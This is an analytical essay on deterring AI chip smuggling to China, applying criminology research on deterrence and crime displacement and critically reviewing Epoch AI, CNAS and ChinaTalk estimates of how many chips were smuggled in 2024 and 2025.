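A simpler way around the problem is to measure enforcement with a number that doesn't depend on recorded crime, such as the number of police officers. Levitt (1998), in *The Relationship Between Crime Reporting and Police*, points out that random errors in recorded crime then make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, though errors related to policing still bias it. Levitt used victim surveys and the ratio of other crimes to murders, which police almost always learn about, to estimate that each extra officer led to about five reported crimes a year that would otherwise have gone unreported. The estimates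 were not always statistically significant, but nearly all showed an increase in reporting. Hiring police can therefore raise recorded crime while actual crime falls.

Analysts of chip smuggling could easily make the shared-denominator mistake, because estimates of smuggling are very uncertain. Suppose smugglers move 200,000 chips in each of two years and officials seize 10,000 each time. If analysts estimate that 100,000 chips were smuggled in the first year and 300,000 in the second, the detection rate will appear to be 10% in the first year and about 3% in the second. Smuggling will seem lower when detection is higher, even though neither changed.

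### Certainty, severity and visible police

In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Nagin restates the conclusion of his influential 2013 review that the chance of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Chalfin and McCrary (2017) reviewed about twenty years of economics research in *Criminal Deterrence* and also found considerable evidence that crime responds to police, and far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment. The Justice Department's research agency, NIJ, makes the same point for policymakers in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016). This finding fits poorly with BIS's use of penalty totals as evidence of deterrence.

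Nagin's claim is limited to the certainty of being caught, which is only the first step toward punishment. Prosecutors must then bring charges, a court must convict and a judge must impose a sentence, but nearly all the evidence concerns whether police catch the offender. It therefore doesn't support policies such as mandatory prison terms, which affect only what happens after an arrest.

The evidence on severity comes from places where punishment changed sharply for some people and not for others. Under California's "three strikes" law, a third serious conviction could mean 25 years or more in prison. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared people with two strikes to similar people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offense. Those with two strikes had an arrest rate about 20% lower, but the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.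 In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors sought much longer sentences for gun crimes, and researchers found no apparent effect. A study of crime histories in Florida found that the drop in offending at 18, when offenders move to the harsher adult courts, was too small to distinguish from zero.

The research isn't unanimous. Levitt (1998), in *The Economics of Crime and the Criminal Justice System*, reports that offending changes sharply when juveniles become subject to the adult courts. Levitt and a co-author also found that certain crimes fell immediately after a California law lengthened the sentences for them. Added prison time can't incapacitate anyone until the original sentence would have ended, so an immediate fall must come from deterrence. Nagin relies instead on the Florida study, which followed individuals, and considers it exceptionally careful.

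Most of these findings fit together if crime falls quickly as punishment rises from a very low level and then more slowly. Nagin thinks the evidence fits that curve better than a straight line. In one randomised experiment, the threat of a short but nearly certain and imminent spell in jail persuaded many people to pay overdue court fines. Lengthening an already long sentence seems to achieve much less.

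Nagin also argues that police deter crime mostly by being present, not by making arrests. Studies found that responding faster to emergency calls did not help police catch offenders, probably because most people call well after the crime. The evidence that visible police reduce crime is clearer. When the terrorism alert level in Washington rose in 2002 and 2003, the number of police around the National Mall went up by about half, according to anecdotal reports, and crime fell. The extra police were not a response to local crime.

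If Nagin is right, clearance rates have a deeper flaw than bad record-keeping, because they leave out the crimes that police deter. A burglar who sees a patrol car and goes home adds nothing to the number of crimes recorded or the number solved. A police force could therefore become much better at preventing crime while its clearance rate stayed the same, or fell if the crimes it prevented were the easily solved ones.

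Researchers usually express the effect of police numbers as an elasticity, the percentage change in crime for each 1% change in police. Chalfin and McCrary (2015), in *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?*, report that existing estimates range from about −0.1 to −1. In *The Effect of Police on Crime*, Chalfin and McCrary (2013) estimate an elasticity of about −0.5 when crimes are weighted by the harm they do, so 10% more police would reduce that harm by about 5%. They corrected for errors in police counts, which they consider a bigger problem for such estimates than the tendency of cities with more crime to hire more officers.

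### Companies and smugglers

Most of this research is about robbers, burglars and young men. Nagin's chapter mentions business crime only once, when describing what happened after German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944. Robbery rose sharply, but fraud was less affected, presumably because patrols had never done much to stop it.

Research on corporate crime is closer to the subject of chips, but there is much less of it. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. They compared former clients of the audit firm Arthur Andersen with other companies. After Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors and came under much closer scrutiny, which exposed hidden frauds. Officials could make a similar estimate for chips by thoroughly checking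 every customer of one distributor, provided they chose the distributor for a reason unrelated to suspicion.

A systematic review of corporate deterrence by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues found little consistent evidence that punishment alone deters violations. Combinations of measures, such as inspections together with penalties, were more effective. These findings fit the research on street crime, but the corporate studies are a poor guide to smugglers because they cover violations ranging from pollution to workplace safety, and most involve legitimate companies that regulators can visit.

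The findings on severity may be less discouraging for BIS than they seem, because they mostly concern people who already faced prison. Companies that broke export rules before 2025 usually faced small fines or none, which puts them near the steep part of Nagin's curve, where a larger penalty could make a real difference. Companies also have lawyers who read about settlements, so they are more likely than a young car thief to know what the penalties are.

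With smugglers abroad, the main obstacle to punishment is often arrest. Suppose investigators identify one overseas broker in five, prosecutors charge half of those, and the United States gets one in five of the people charged into custody. The chance of punishment is then 2%, and doubling the sentence doesn't change it. If help from the Malaysian or Singaporean police raised the share in custody to three in five, the chance would triple to 6%. An indictment without an arrest can still harm the broker, who may lose bank accounts, suppliers and the freedom to travel. Nagin similarly notes that informal costs, such as the loss of social standing, can exceed the formal punishment.

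It is also unclear who would fill the role of the patrol officer. Smugglers don't routinely see BIS agents, but they do deal with distributors, server makers, freight companies and banks, any of which can ask awkward questions before a chip moves. If deterrence comes from visible guardianship, a salesperson who insists on seeing the data centre might prevent more smuggling than a prosecutor.

The small number of smugglers makes deterrence harder to measure. A large city has thousands of robberies a year, so a change in robbers' behaviour shows up in the totals. In chip smuggling, a few networks may handle much of the traffic, as the alleged $2.5 billion Supermicro scheme suggests. Arresting the members of one network could cut smuggling substantially through incapacitation alone, without deterring anyone else.

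Chip smuggling is also much more profitable than burglary, so a risk that would deter a burglar may not deter a broker. But Chalfin and McCrary found that crime responds to the availability of decent legal jobs as well as to police. A broker who can earn a good living from licensed sales has less reason to smuggle.

For these reasons, the elasticities from policing shouldn't be applied to export controls. An elasticity of −0.5 would imply that BIS's proposed expansion from 299 to 669 enforcement positions would cut smuggling by a third, but the −0.5 comes from studies of uniformed police in American cities, mostly after much smaller changes in staffing. To estimate an elasticity for chip smuggling, BIS would have to increase checks in some places and not others, for reasons unrelated to how much smuggling it expected there, as police departments have done with patrols.

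## Patrol experiments and the measurement of displacement

Patrol experiments are most convincing when researchers randomly choose which places get extra police. They also track crime on the surrounding streets, in case it has moved there.

Critics of concentrated policing argue that it only moves crime to nearby areas. The same objection applies when an export agency tightens checks in one transit country. Most policing research suggests that displacement is not a serious problem, but the largest experiment found evidence that some types of crime moved, and smuggling resembles those types more than the ones that did not move.

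### Jersey City

Early trials of concentrated policing usually treated displacement as a side issue. David Weisburd and colleagues designed a study in Jersey City, New Jersey, to look for it, and published the main results in 2006. *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2010) describes the design. The researchers chose one small area with a lot of street prostitution and another with a lot of drug dealing and violence. They wanted to study crimes that people commit for money, because they assumed those offenders would feel pressure to carry on elsewhere. They drew two buffer zones around each area, one on the adjacent blocks and one further out.

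Police assigned two full-time officers to the prostitution site and arrested clients in seven undercover operations. At the drug site, they replaced the usual two officers with a nine-officer task force, and prosecutors fast-tracked cases against 21 violent offenders. The buffer zones got no extra police. Officers carried maps showing the site boundaries and had to justify any arrest outside them.

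Trained observers counted what they saw on single blocks for 20 minutes at a time, in more than 6,000 sessions before, during and after the operations. The researchers relied on these counts rather than on police records, which extra policing can change.

Observed prostitution fell by almost 70% in the target area in the first month. Adjusted for citywide trends, it also fell by 63% in the adjacent zone and 55% in the outer one. Drug activity fell by 55% in its target area in the first month. It also fell in the buffer zones, but it was so rare there to begin with that the declines were not statistically significant at the 5% level. Criminologists call such a decline in neighbouring places a diffusion of benefits, the opposite of displacement.

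The Jersey City study was not a randomised experiment. Weisburd and colleagues picked both sites and had no comparison sites, so they used emergency calls from the whole city to adjust for general trends. If something else had reduced prostitution in that part of the city, the buffer zones would also have improved. The sharp drop in the first month makes a coincidence less likely, but a comparison site would have provided better evidence.

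Interviews help explain why so few offenders moved. Only three of the prostitutes (about 10%) and six of the people arrested at the drug site (about 12%) reported changing location. Most lived close to where they worked, and other areas already had established dealers. "You can't deal in areas you aren't living in; it ain't your turf," one told the researchers. Offenders more often changed their methods. Some prostitutes arranged to meet clients in advance, which kept them off the street, and several worked very late at night or very early in the morning.

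Weisburd and colleagues suggest two reasons for the diffusion. Police had taken some offenders off the streets for long periods, and those people had probably also been active in the surrounding blocks. Offenders also didn't know where the operation ended or how long it would last, so they may have avoided nearby streets as well. This avoidance depends on offenders not knowing the limits of enforcement, and export rules partly reveal those limits. A broker can read which five countries the rule of 16 November 2026 added, but not which crates officials will open, so extra inspections seem more likely than extra licence requirements to deter brokers in neighbouring countries.

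### Bogotá

In 2016 the city of Bogotá ran a much larger test. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services such as lighting and clean-up, both, or neither. According to the manuscript of the same paper (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019), the 756 streets with extra patrols got about 77 more minutes of police time a day, on top of the usual 92. The city hired no new officers, but told each patrol to spend twice as long on two of the roughly 130 streets it covered.

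Even when patrols are assigned at random, a comparison between streets can be misleading if crime moves from one to another. Suppose two streets have 100 thefts each, and extra patrols on one of them cut its thefts to 90. If the other ten thefts move to the second street, it has 110. A researcher comparing the two streets would conclude that the patrols prevented 20 thefts, when they prevented none.

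Blattman and colleagues therefore sorted the untreated streets by their distance from the nearest treated street: up to 250 metres, 250 to 500 metres, and more than 500 metres. They set these bands before analysing the data. Extra crime in the nearer bands would be evidence of displacement, and streets too far away to be affected could serve as the comparison group.

Neighbouring streets usually fell into the same band, so hundreds of streets in one part of the city might count as little more than a single piece of evidence. Standard formulas would then overstate how precise the estimates were. The researchers instead simulated the random assignment many times and checked how often chance alone produced a difference as large as the one they observed.

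The best estimate is that the patrols and services prevented about 100 crimes on the treated streets, while reported crime citywide rose by about 800, or 2%. That implies about 900 extra crimes on other streets. The 90% confidence interval for the citywide change includes zero, so this isn't strong evidence that the programme increased crime. But the published version rules out a citywide reduction of more than 2%, which is a poor result for a policy that doubled patrol time on hundreds of streets.

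Property and violent crime seem to have responded differently. Across treated and nearby streets, the effects add up to 990 more reported property crimes and 177 fewer violent crimes. Neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference between them is. The claim that property crime was more prone to move is therefore safer than the claim that violent crime fell. The manuscript's abstract reports a 5% drop in homicides and rapes, while its introduction gives 1% for homicides and sexual assaults. The published abstract doesn't mention any drop.

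Blattman and colleagues think motive may be the explanation. A thief who sees a police officer still wants money and can walk to the next street, but a fight that police prevent may not happen later or elsewhere. Chip smuggling is planned and done for profit, so by this reasoning it should move elsewhere, as theft does. The manuscript cites two other studies that are consistent with this explanation. The economist Melissa Dell found that when Mexico stepped up enforcement against drug trafficking, the traffic moved to nearby municipalities. An experiment in India found that drunk drivers avoided police checkpoints by taking other roads.

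Dell's result is probably the closest of these to the chip trade, because traffickers need to get goods to a destination and care less about which road they use. The dealers in Jersey City, by contrast, sold to customers on a particular corner and could lose those customers or their safety by moving.

Bogotá also shows why smaller studies may have missed displacement. If the 900 extra crimes all happened within 250 metres of a treated street, they were spread over about 78,000 streets, or roughly one for every 87 streets in eight months. The median study of concentrated policing had fewer than 30 treated places, and some studies looked only one or two blocks beyond theirs. A study of that size couldn't detect displacement spread so thinly, even if it cancelled the whole benefit.

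### The kinds of displacement

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit, such as better security at cash machines, and concluded that displacement is the exception. *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a guide for police, breaks the results down by type of displacement. The table adds a hypothetical example of each type from the chip trade. The review didn't cover new offenders taking over from old ones, which Guerette calls replacement because nobody has changed their behaviour to avoid the police.

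| What changes | Hypothetical example | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | A broker ships through a different country | 62 of 272 tests (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Time | A broker stores chips until an inspection campaign ends | 11 of 31 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| Target | A broker switches to another restricted chip that officials check less often | 26 of 80 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
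| Method | A broker sets up a shell company instead of forging export papers, or a buyer rents computing power abroad | 11 of 49 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Offence | A broker smuggles parts for chip-making machines instead | 36 of 140 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Offender | A competitor takes over the customers of a broker who has gone to prison | not covered | not covered |

Across all the tests, researchers found displacement in 26% and diffusion in 27%. Place was the only type for which diffusion was more common than displacement. For the other four types together, researchers found displacement in 28% of tests and diffusion in 17%. This matters for chips because a smuggler can change the product, the paperwork or the timing without changing the route.

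These percentages count how often researchers reported a shift, whether small or large. Researchers may also test for a change of timing or target mainly when they already suspect one, which would inflate the rates for those types. Guerette and Bowers could compare the size of the effects in 13 of the studies. In those, when displacement to other places occurred, it tended to be smaller than the gain from the intervention.

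Guerette warns that some displacement can't be detected, because offenders move to a jurisdiction that shares no data or switch to an offence that is harder to discover. Both seem easier for an international smuggler than for a burglar. Guerette also expects career criminals and people who offend for money to be more likely to move than opportunists, though much of this theory is untested.

Displacement doesn't always mean that a control has failed. Guerette calls it benign when the new offences do less harm than the old ones. A smuggler who switches to a much weaker chip still breaks the law, but the buyer gets less computing power, so researchers should measure displacement in computing power as well as shipments.

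Replacement is a bigger problem for claims about deterrence. If a competitor takes over a jailed broker's customers within a month, the arrest evidently didn't deter the competitor. The jailed broker has stopped smuggling, but the number of smuggled chips may be the same as before.

### The weighted displacement quotient

British crime researchers Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson devised a single number for comparing displacement with the benefit of a police operation. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, call it the weighted displacement quotient:

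(B1/C1 − B0/C0) ÷ (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

A is the number of crimes in the treated area, B the number in the surrounding buffer area and C the number in a comparison area that the operation shouldn't affect. The 0 and 1 mean before and after the operation. Dividing by C removes any trend that all three areas share.

Multiplying the top and bottom by C1 makes the formula easier to follow. The top becomes B1 − B0 × C1/C0, the buffer's actual count minus the count it would have had if it had changed in proportion to the comparison area. The bottom is the same calculation for the treated area. The quotient is therefore the change in the buffer divided by the change in the treated area, after removing the general trend from both.

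An example with real counts comes from an English neighbourhood of mostly rented homes, where Lancashire police combined enforcement with better lighting, fencing and youth work. The figures are in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Illustration of the Use of the GE, NE, WDQ, and TNE*:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Treated area (A) | 207 | 110 |
| Buffer area (B) | 178 | 157 |
| Comparison area (C) | 308 | 318 |

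Crime in the comparison area rose by about 3%. If it had risen at the same rate in the other two areas, the treated area would have had 214 crimes and the buffer 184. The treated area had 104 fewer than that and the buffer 27 fewer, so the quotient is −27 ÷ −104, or 0.26. The Center prints 0.411, which is an arithmetic error.

The rows of the next table differ only in the buffer's final count. The first row shows what actually happened.

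| Buffer count afterwards | Compared with the 184 expected | Quotient | Crimes prevented in both areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 157 | 27 fewer | 0.26 | 130.5 |
| 184 | no difference | 0 | 103.5 |
| 230 | 46 more | −0.45 | 57.5 |
| 300 | 116 more | −1.12 | −12.5 |

A quotient above 0 means the benefits spread to the buffer, and a quotient above 1 means the buffer gained more than the treated area did. A quotient between 0 and −1 means crime moved to the buffer, but the operation still prevented more than it displaced. A quotient below −1 means displacement was larger than the gain, so the two areas together had more crime than expected.

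This reading works only if crime fell in the treated area relative to the comparison area. If it rose both there and in the buffer, the quotient is positive, which falsely suggests a diffusion of benefits. The quotient is also unstable when the operation achieved little, because its denominator is then close to zero. A similar calculation for Bogotá, with about 900 crimes displaced and 100 prevented, gives −9, but the size of that figure partly reflects how small and uncertain the 100 is.

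The quotient also doesn't include a margin of error. If crimes in Lancashire happened independently, chance would typically make the buffer's count differ from its expected count by about 24 crimes, so a drop of 27 is weak evidence that the benefits spread. The treated area's fall of 104 is about four times the typical variation there, so it is much harder to attribute to chance.

### What counts as nearby for a chip

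An analyst has to choose the buffer before seeing the results. With a few dozen possible transit countries, violations will nearly always happen to rise in some and fall in others, so an analyst who chooses afterwards can pick a neighbour where they rose to show displacement, or one where they fell to show diffusion.

Guerette gives three criteria for choosing a buffer. There should be a reason to expect violations to move there, its size should be in proportion to the treated area, and no other operation should be affecting it. A large buffer hides displacement because fifty extra crimes are obvious in an area that usually has 200 but hard to detect in one that usually has 10,000.

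Distance is a sensible guide to where a thief on foot might go next, but a broker can fly chips to almost anywhere. The neighbours of a transit country therefore have to be defined by cost and paperwork, as the places where a broker could get the same servers for about the same price, with no harder licence to obtain, and send them on to China as easily. These might include a country on another continent and exclude one across a land border. The shipments that C4ADS traced to Hong Kong and China went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and India borders neither of the other two. A test of Malaysia's permit rule that covered only its immediate neighbours could therefore miss much of any displacement.

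A comparison area is also harder to find. If brokers can move anywhere, some may move to the comparison country, which raises C1. The treated country then looks better than it should, and displacement to the buffer looks smaller than it is. Researchers could instead compare restricted chips with similar electronics that need no licence and travel through the same countries, provided that demand for the two would otherwise have moved together.

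Displaced smuggling will be harder to notice if it spreads across many countries. If smugglers leaving one country spread evenly across ten others, the rise in each might be too small to see, as the rise in crime was on individual streets in Bogotá. But if a large network moved its whole business to one new country, smuggling there would jump suddenly, and an analyst who looked only at the average across the ten countries could miss it.

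The most serious difficulty is what to count. The quotient assumes that the counts measure violations equally well before and after the operation, but more checks in one country will uncover more violations there. In this invented example, officials in the treated country raise the share of diversions they detect from 5% to 20%, while the share stays at 5% elsewhere:

| | Actual diversions before | Actual diversions after | Recorded before | Recorded after |
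|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated country | 1,000 | 800 | 50 | 160 |
| Buffer country | 1,000 | 1,200 | 50 | 60 |
| Comparison country | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |

The true quotient is −1, because all 200 diversions that left the treated country moved to the buffer. The recorded cases give 0.09, which an analyst could mistake for a slight diffusion of benefits. Weisburd and colleagues avoided this problem by putting their own observers on the street. Blattman and colleagues used police reports but also surveyed about 24,000 residents, and found no sign that the extra patrols had changed how much crime people reported.

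## Estimates of how many chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025

Nobody can directly count the banned chips in China's data centres, so analysts estimate the number from indictments, news reports and online listings. The most detailed public attempt is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

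An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second. On this scale, the older A100 is about 0.3 H100e and the newer B200 is about 2.5.

The estimate is good evidence that many chips were smuggled. It can't show whether enforcement reduced smuggling, because Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling is ever discovered, and the answer depends mostly on that guess.

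### Adding up the alleged cases

Epoch AI makes two separate estimates of how many chips were smuggled. The diversion estimate is of chips that left the legal supply chain, and the resale estimate is of chips that reached buyers in China.

Epoch AI's diversion estimate starts from 12 alleged cases in 2024 and 2025, involving about 157,000 chips with the computing power of 282,000 H100s. Two of them, the alleged schemes at Supermicro and at the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up 89% of the computing power. The other ten range from a distributor's 10,000 H100s to a student's six A100s. Epoch AI left out diversions known to have failed, so the estimate is meant to cover only completed smuggling.

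Epoch AI then discounts the cases, because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China. It assumes that the reports are about 80% accurate overall, that between half and all of the alleged Supermicro servers went to China, and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips did. It then raises the total by dividing it by the detection rate, the share of smuggled computing power that has come to light through prosecutors or journalists. The median estimate is about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

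The estimate of 282,000 H100e falls to about 153,000 if we take the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for Supermicro and Megaspeed and then count 80% of the resulting total. To show the effect of the detection rate, the table divides both figures by different rates.

| Assumed detection rate | Total if every allegation is true (282,000 H100e) | Total after the discounts (153,000 H100e) |
|---|---|---|
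| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The last column runs from 190,000 to 1.5 million, almost all of Epoch AI's published range for the diversion estimate. So not knowing the detection rate could by itself explain nearly all of the uncertainty, and better evidence about individual cases would barely narrow the range.

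### Where the 25% comes from

Epoch AI's report gives the detection rate a median of 25% and a 90% range of 10% to 80% in its text, but a median of 24.5% and a range of 10% to 60% in a note. The note probably describes the model that Epoch AI ran. Elsewhere in the model, Epoch AI uses lognormal distributions, which are skewed curves whose median is the square root of the product of the two ends of the range. That formula gives 24.5% for a range of 10% to 60%, and 28% for 10% to 80%. The discrepancy affects only the low end of the smuggling estimate.

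The 25% detection rate for smuggling is based partly on rates for other offences. Epoch AI cites 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud, and the fraud figure is presumably the one that Dyck, Morse and Zingales derived from Arthur Andersen's former clients. Smuggling should be harder to detect than either, because a tax authority has a list of taxpayers and a listed company has to publish accounts, but BIS has no list of brokers.

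Epoch AI argues for a fairly high detection rate because officials can discover a shipment without intercepting it. If they ever catch a repeat offender, they can trace the earlier shipments too. This seems right for large networks, which leave invoices and messages behind. The argument is weaker for recent smuggling because investigations take time. For example, BIS had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the alleged front company long before the indictment made the case public. If investigators had uncovered a smaller share of the smuggling from late 2025 than from 2024 when Epoch AI wrote, using a single rate for both years underestimates smuggling in 2025.

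The figure could also be far too high. The criminology paper *Estimating Risks of Arrest and Criminal Populations* (2019) estimated that about 42,500 people in Quebec were at risk of arrest for offences involving amphetamine-type drugs. Police had arrested 4,989 of them, or 12%. If the discounted chip cases were also 12% of the total, the total would be about 1.3 million H100e. The 12% doesn't transfer directly, because it is a share of people and Epoch AI counts computing power, but it is no worse a precedent than tax evasion.

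### Counting the sellers

For its resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells, without using the detection rate. The method comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

Counts of sellers come mostly from journalists. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors of banned chips on Chinese online marketplaces and reached 25 of them, and a month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops. Selling the chips isn't illegal inside China, so sellers can advertise, which makes the market much easier to observe than the smuggling itself. Grunewald and Fist took 70 as their central estimate and assumed the true number might be half or double that, which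 gave a 90% range of 38 to 150. They assumed each seller sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the two ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips per seller a year, which multiply to roughly 120,000 chips. Multiplying the two low ends gives 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two high ends gives 1.8 million. Both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so analysts run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each input thousands of times, multiplies each pair and records the spread of the results.

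For 2025, Epoch AI widened its range for the number of sellers to between 20 and 200, because fewer reporters counted them that year. It also raised its ceiling on each seller's sales during the H20 ban to about 40,000 chips a year, since the Financial Times had reported that a single seller moved almost $400 million worth in about three months. It assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and scaled up for the rest, which end users import through their own shell companies. The resulting median is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

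The width of the estimated range also depends on how much sellers' sales vary together. If every seller in a simulated year sells the same amount, the total varies widely between runs. If each seller's sales are independent, high and low sellers cancel out and the range becomes too narrow. Epoch AI chose a middle option, combining a market-wide shock with separate variation for each seller. This is sensible, but the balance between the two is not based on data.

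The sales figures are the weakest part of the estimate because the evidence for them is thin. Grunewald and Fist write that news reports suggest an average of about 200 chips a year per seller, but they use 200 as the bottom of their range because reporters also found single orders of 2,000 to 4,800 chips, so a few sellers must be far above average. But an average already includes the large sellers. If 200 were the true average, 70 sellers would move 14,000 chips a year, a tenth of the paper's final estimate. The 200 may also be too low, since one order of 4,800 would raise the average for 70 sellers by almost 70.

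Multiplying the number of sellers by sales per seller can also count the same chip twice. If an importer sells 500 smuggled chips to a dealer who resells them online, this method counts 1,000 chips.

Grunewald and Fist's own search of three Chinese platforms has similar problems. They found 57 listings for servers and 75 for single cards. Some sellers on one of the platforms stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. Applying those averages to every listing gives a total of around 100,000 chips in December 2024, but Grunewald and Fist warn that some listings were probably fake. They treat the search mainly as proof that a market exists, and it doesn't show more than that.

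### Blending the two results

Epoch AI combines the estimates by taking a weighted average of a random draw from each. It gives the diversion estimate more weight because indictments include specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale estimate because, according to Epoch AI, both distributions have a long tail of very high values, which pulls the median of the averaged draws upwards.

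Averaging the two estimates, which have ranges of 180,000–1.6 million and 230,000–2.3 million, also produces a narrower range of 290,000–1.6 million. This much narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent, so that they tend to offset each other. Epoch AI seems to have assumed independence, because fitting lognormal curves to the two published ranges and averaging independent draws with equal weights reproduces its combined range. But five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in its resale evidence. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the combined range would be about 200,000 to 1.9 million. The correct range is probably between these two.

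Epoch AI also writes that it is "almost certain" the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e. Its 90% range supports slightly less confidence, because it starts at 290,000 and leaves about a 5% chance of a lower total.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of the low tens of thousands to several hundred thousand. Besides the online sellers, they modelled a second route, in which cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia order chips for their own data centres and send some on to China. They assumed one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. They put a 75% chance on the online sellers being the only major route, a 20% chance on both routes operating, and a 5% chance on the whole framework being wrong.

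They acknowledge that the estimate is extrapolated from a small set of public reports. They also looked more for ways large-scale smuggling could succeed than for ways it could fail, so they expect to have underestimated the difficulties.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, takes its 2024 estimate of 140,000 chips from Grunewald and Fist and adds a simulated estimate of 312,000 H100e for 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's conversion of Grunewald and Fist's chips into H100e.

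| H100e, median and 90% range | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000, taken from Grunewald and Fist | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | no estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | no estimate | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates differ more about which chips were smuggled than about how many. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates 280,000 chips and puts ChinaTalk's figure at 216,000. But Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. For 2024, ChinaTalk treats every smuggled chip as an H100, although about a third were A100s in Grunewald and Fist's model. Correcting this would lower ChinaTalk's total by about 37,000.

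The agreement between the medians is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk built on Grunewald and Fist's estimate, and Epoch AI reused their method and most of their numbers for its resale estimate. All three also rely on the same handful of newspaper investigations.

### Smuggled chips in China's total stock

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100 equivalents in all, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about a seventh of the 20 million that the leading chip designers have sold worldwide.

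| Source | H100e, median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |

By this count, China smuggled in about as much computing power as it bought legally. The comparison somewhat overstates smuggling relative to legal purchases, because H100e doesn't account for memory. The H20, which made up about half of the legal total, was designed for running finished models, where memory speed matters a lot. According to ChinaTalk, it is arguably better than the H100 at that work.

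Epoch AI's figures cover only chips inside China, and its estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips would be roughly a third of the chips there. At the top of its range, smuggling would be the main source of China's computing power. Grunewald, one of the two CNAS researchers, has since estimated in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's median estimates give a share of 52%.

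China's total computing power provides only a very weak check on the smuggling estimate. In principle, an analyst who knew the total could subtract legal purchases and domestic production and treat the remainder as smuggled. ChinaTalk separately estimated the total from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and also got about 2.8 million H100e. But doubling the smuggled part would raise the total to only 3.3 million, well inside the range for the total. The range for Chinese-made chips alone is more than half a million H100e wide, which is larger than the smuggling estimate.

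A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that puts the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If officials count 16-bit operations, as seems likely, that equals about 1.6 million H100s. Subtracting ChinaTalk's 1.36 million for legal and domestic chips would leave roughly 240,000 smuggled. The two figures' units don't quite match, and nobody outside the Chinese government knows whether the official figure includes smuggled chips.

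Epoch AI's total for China can't be used to check its smuggling estimate, because the total has included that estimate since April 2026. Before then, Epoch AI's data on who owns AI chips left out smuggled chips.

### Nvidia's position

Nvidia has long said that smuggling is minor or undocumented. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said there was no evidence of diversion to China and that the company's hardware was too large to smuggle easily (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). More recently the company called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. By early December 2026 Huang had acknowledged that Nvidia chips were smuggled into China, according to the title of TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips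 were smuggled into China* (2026).

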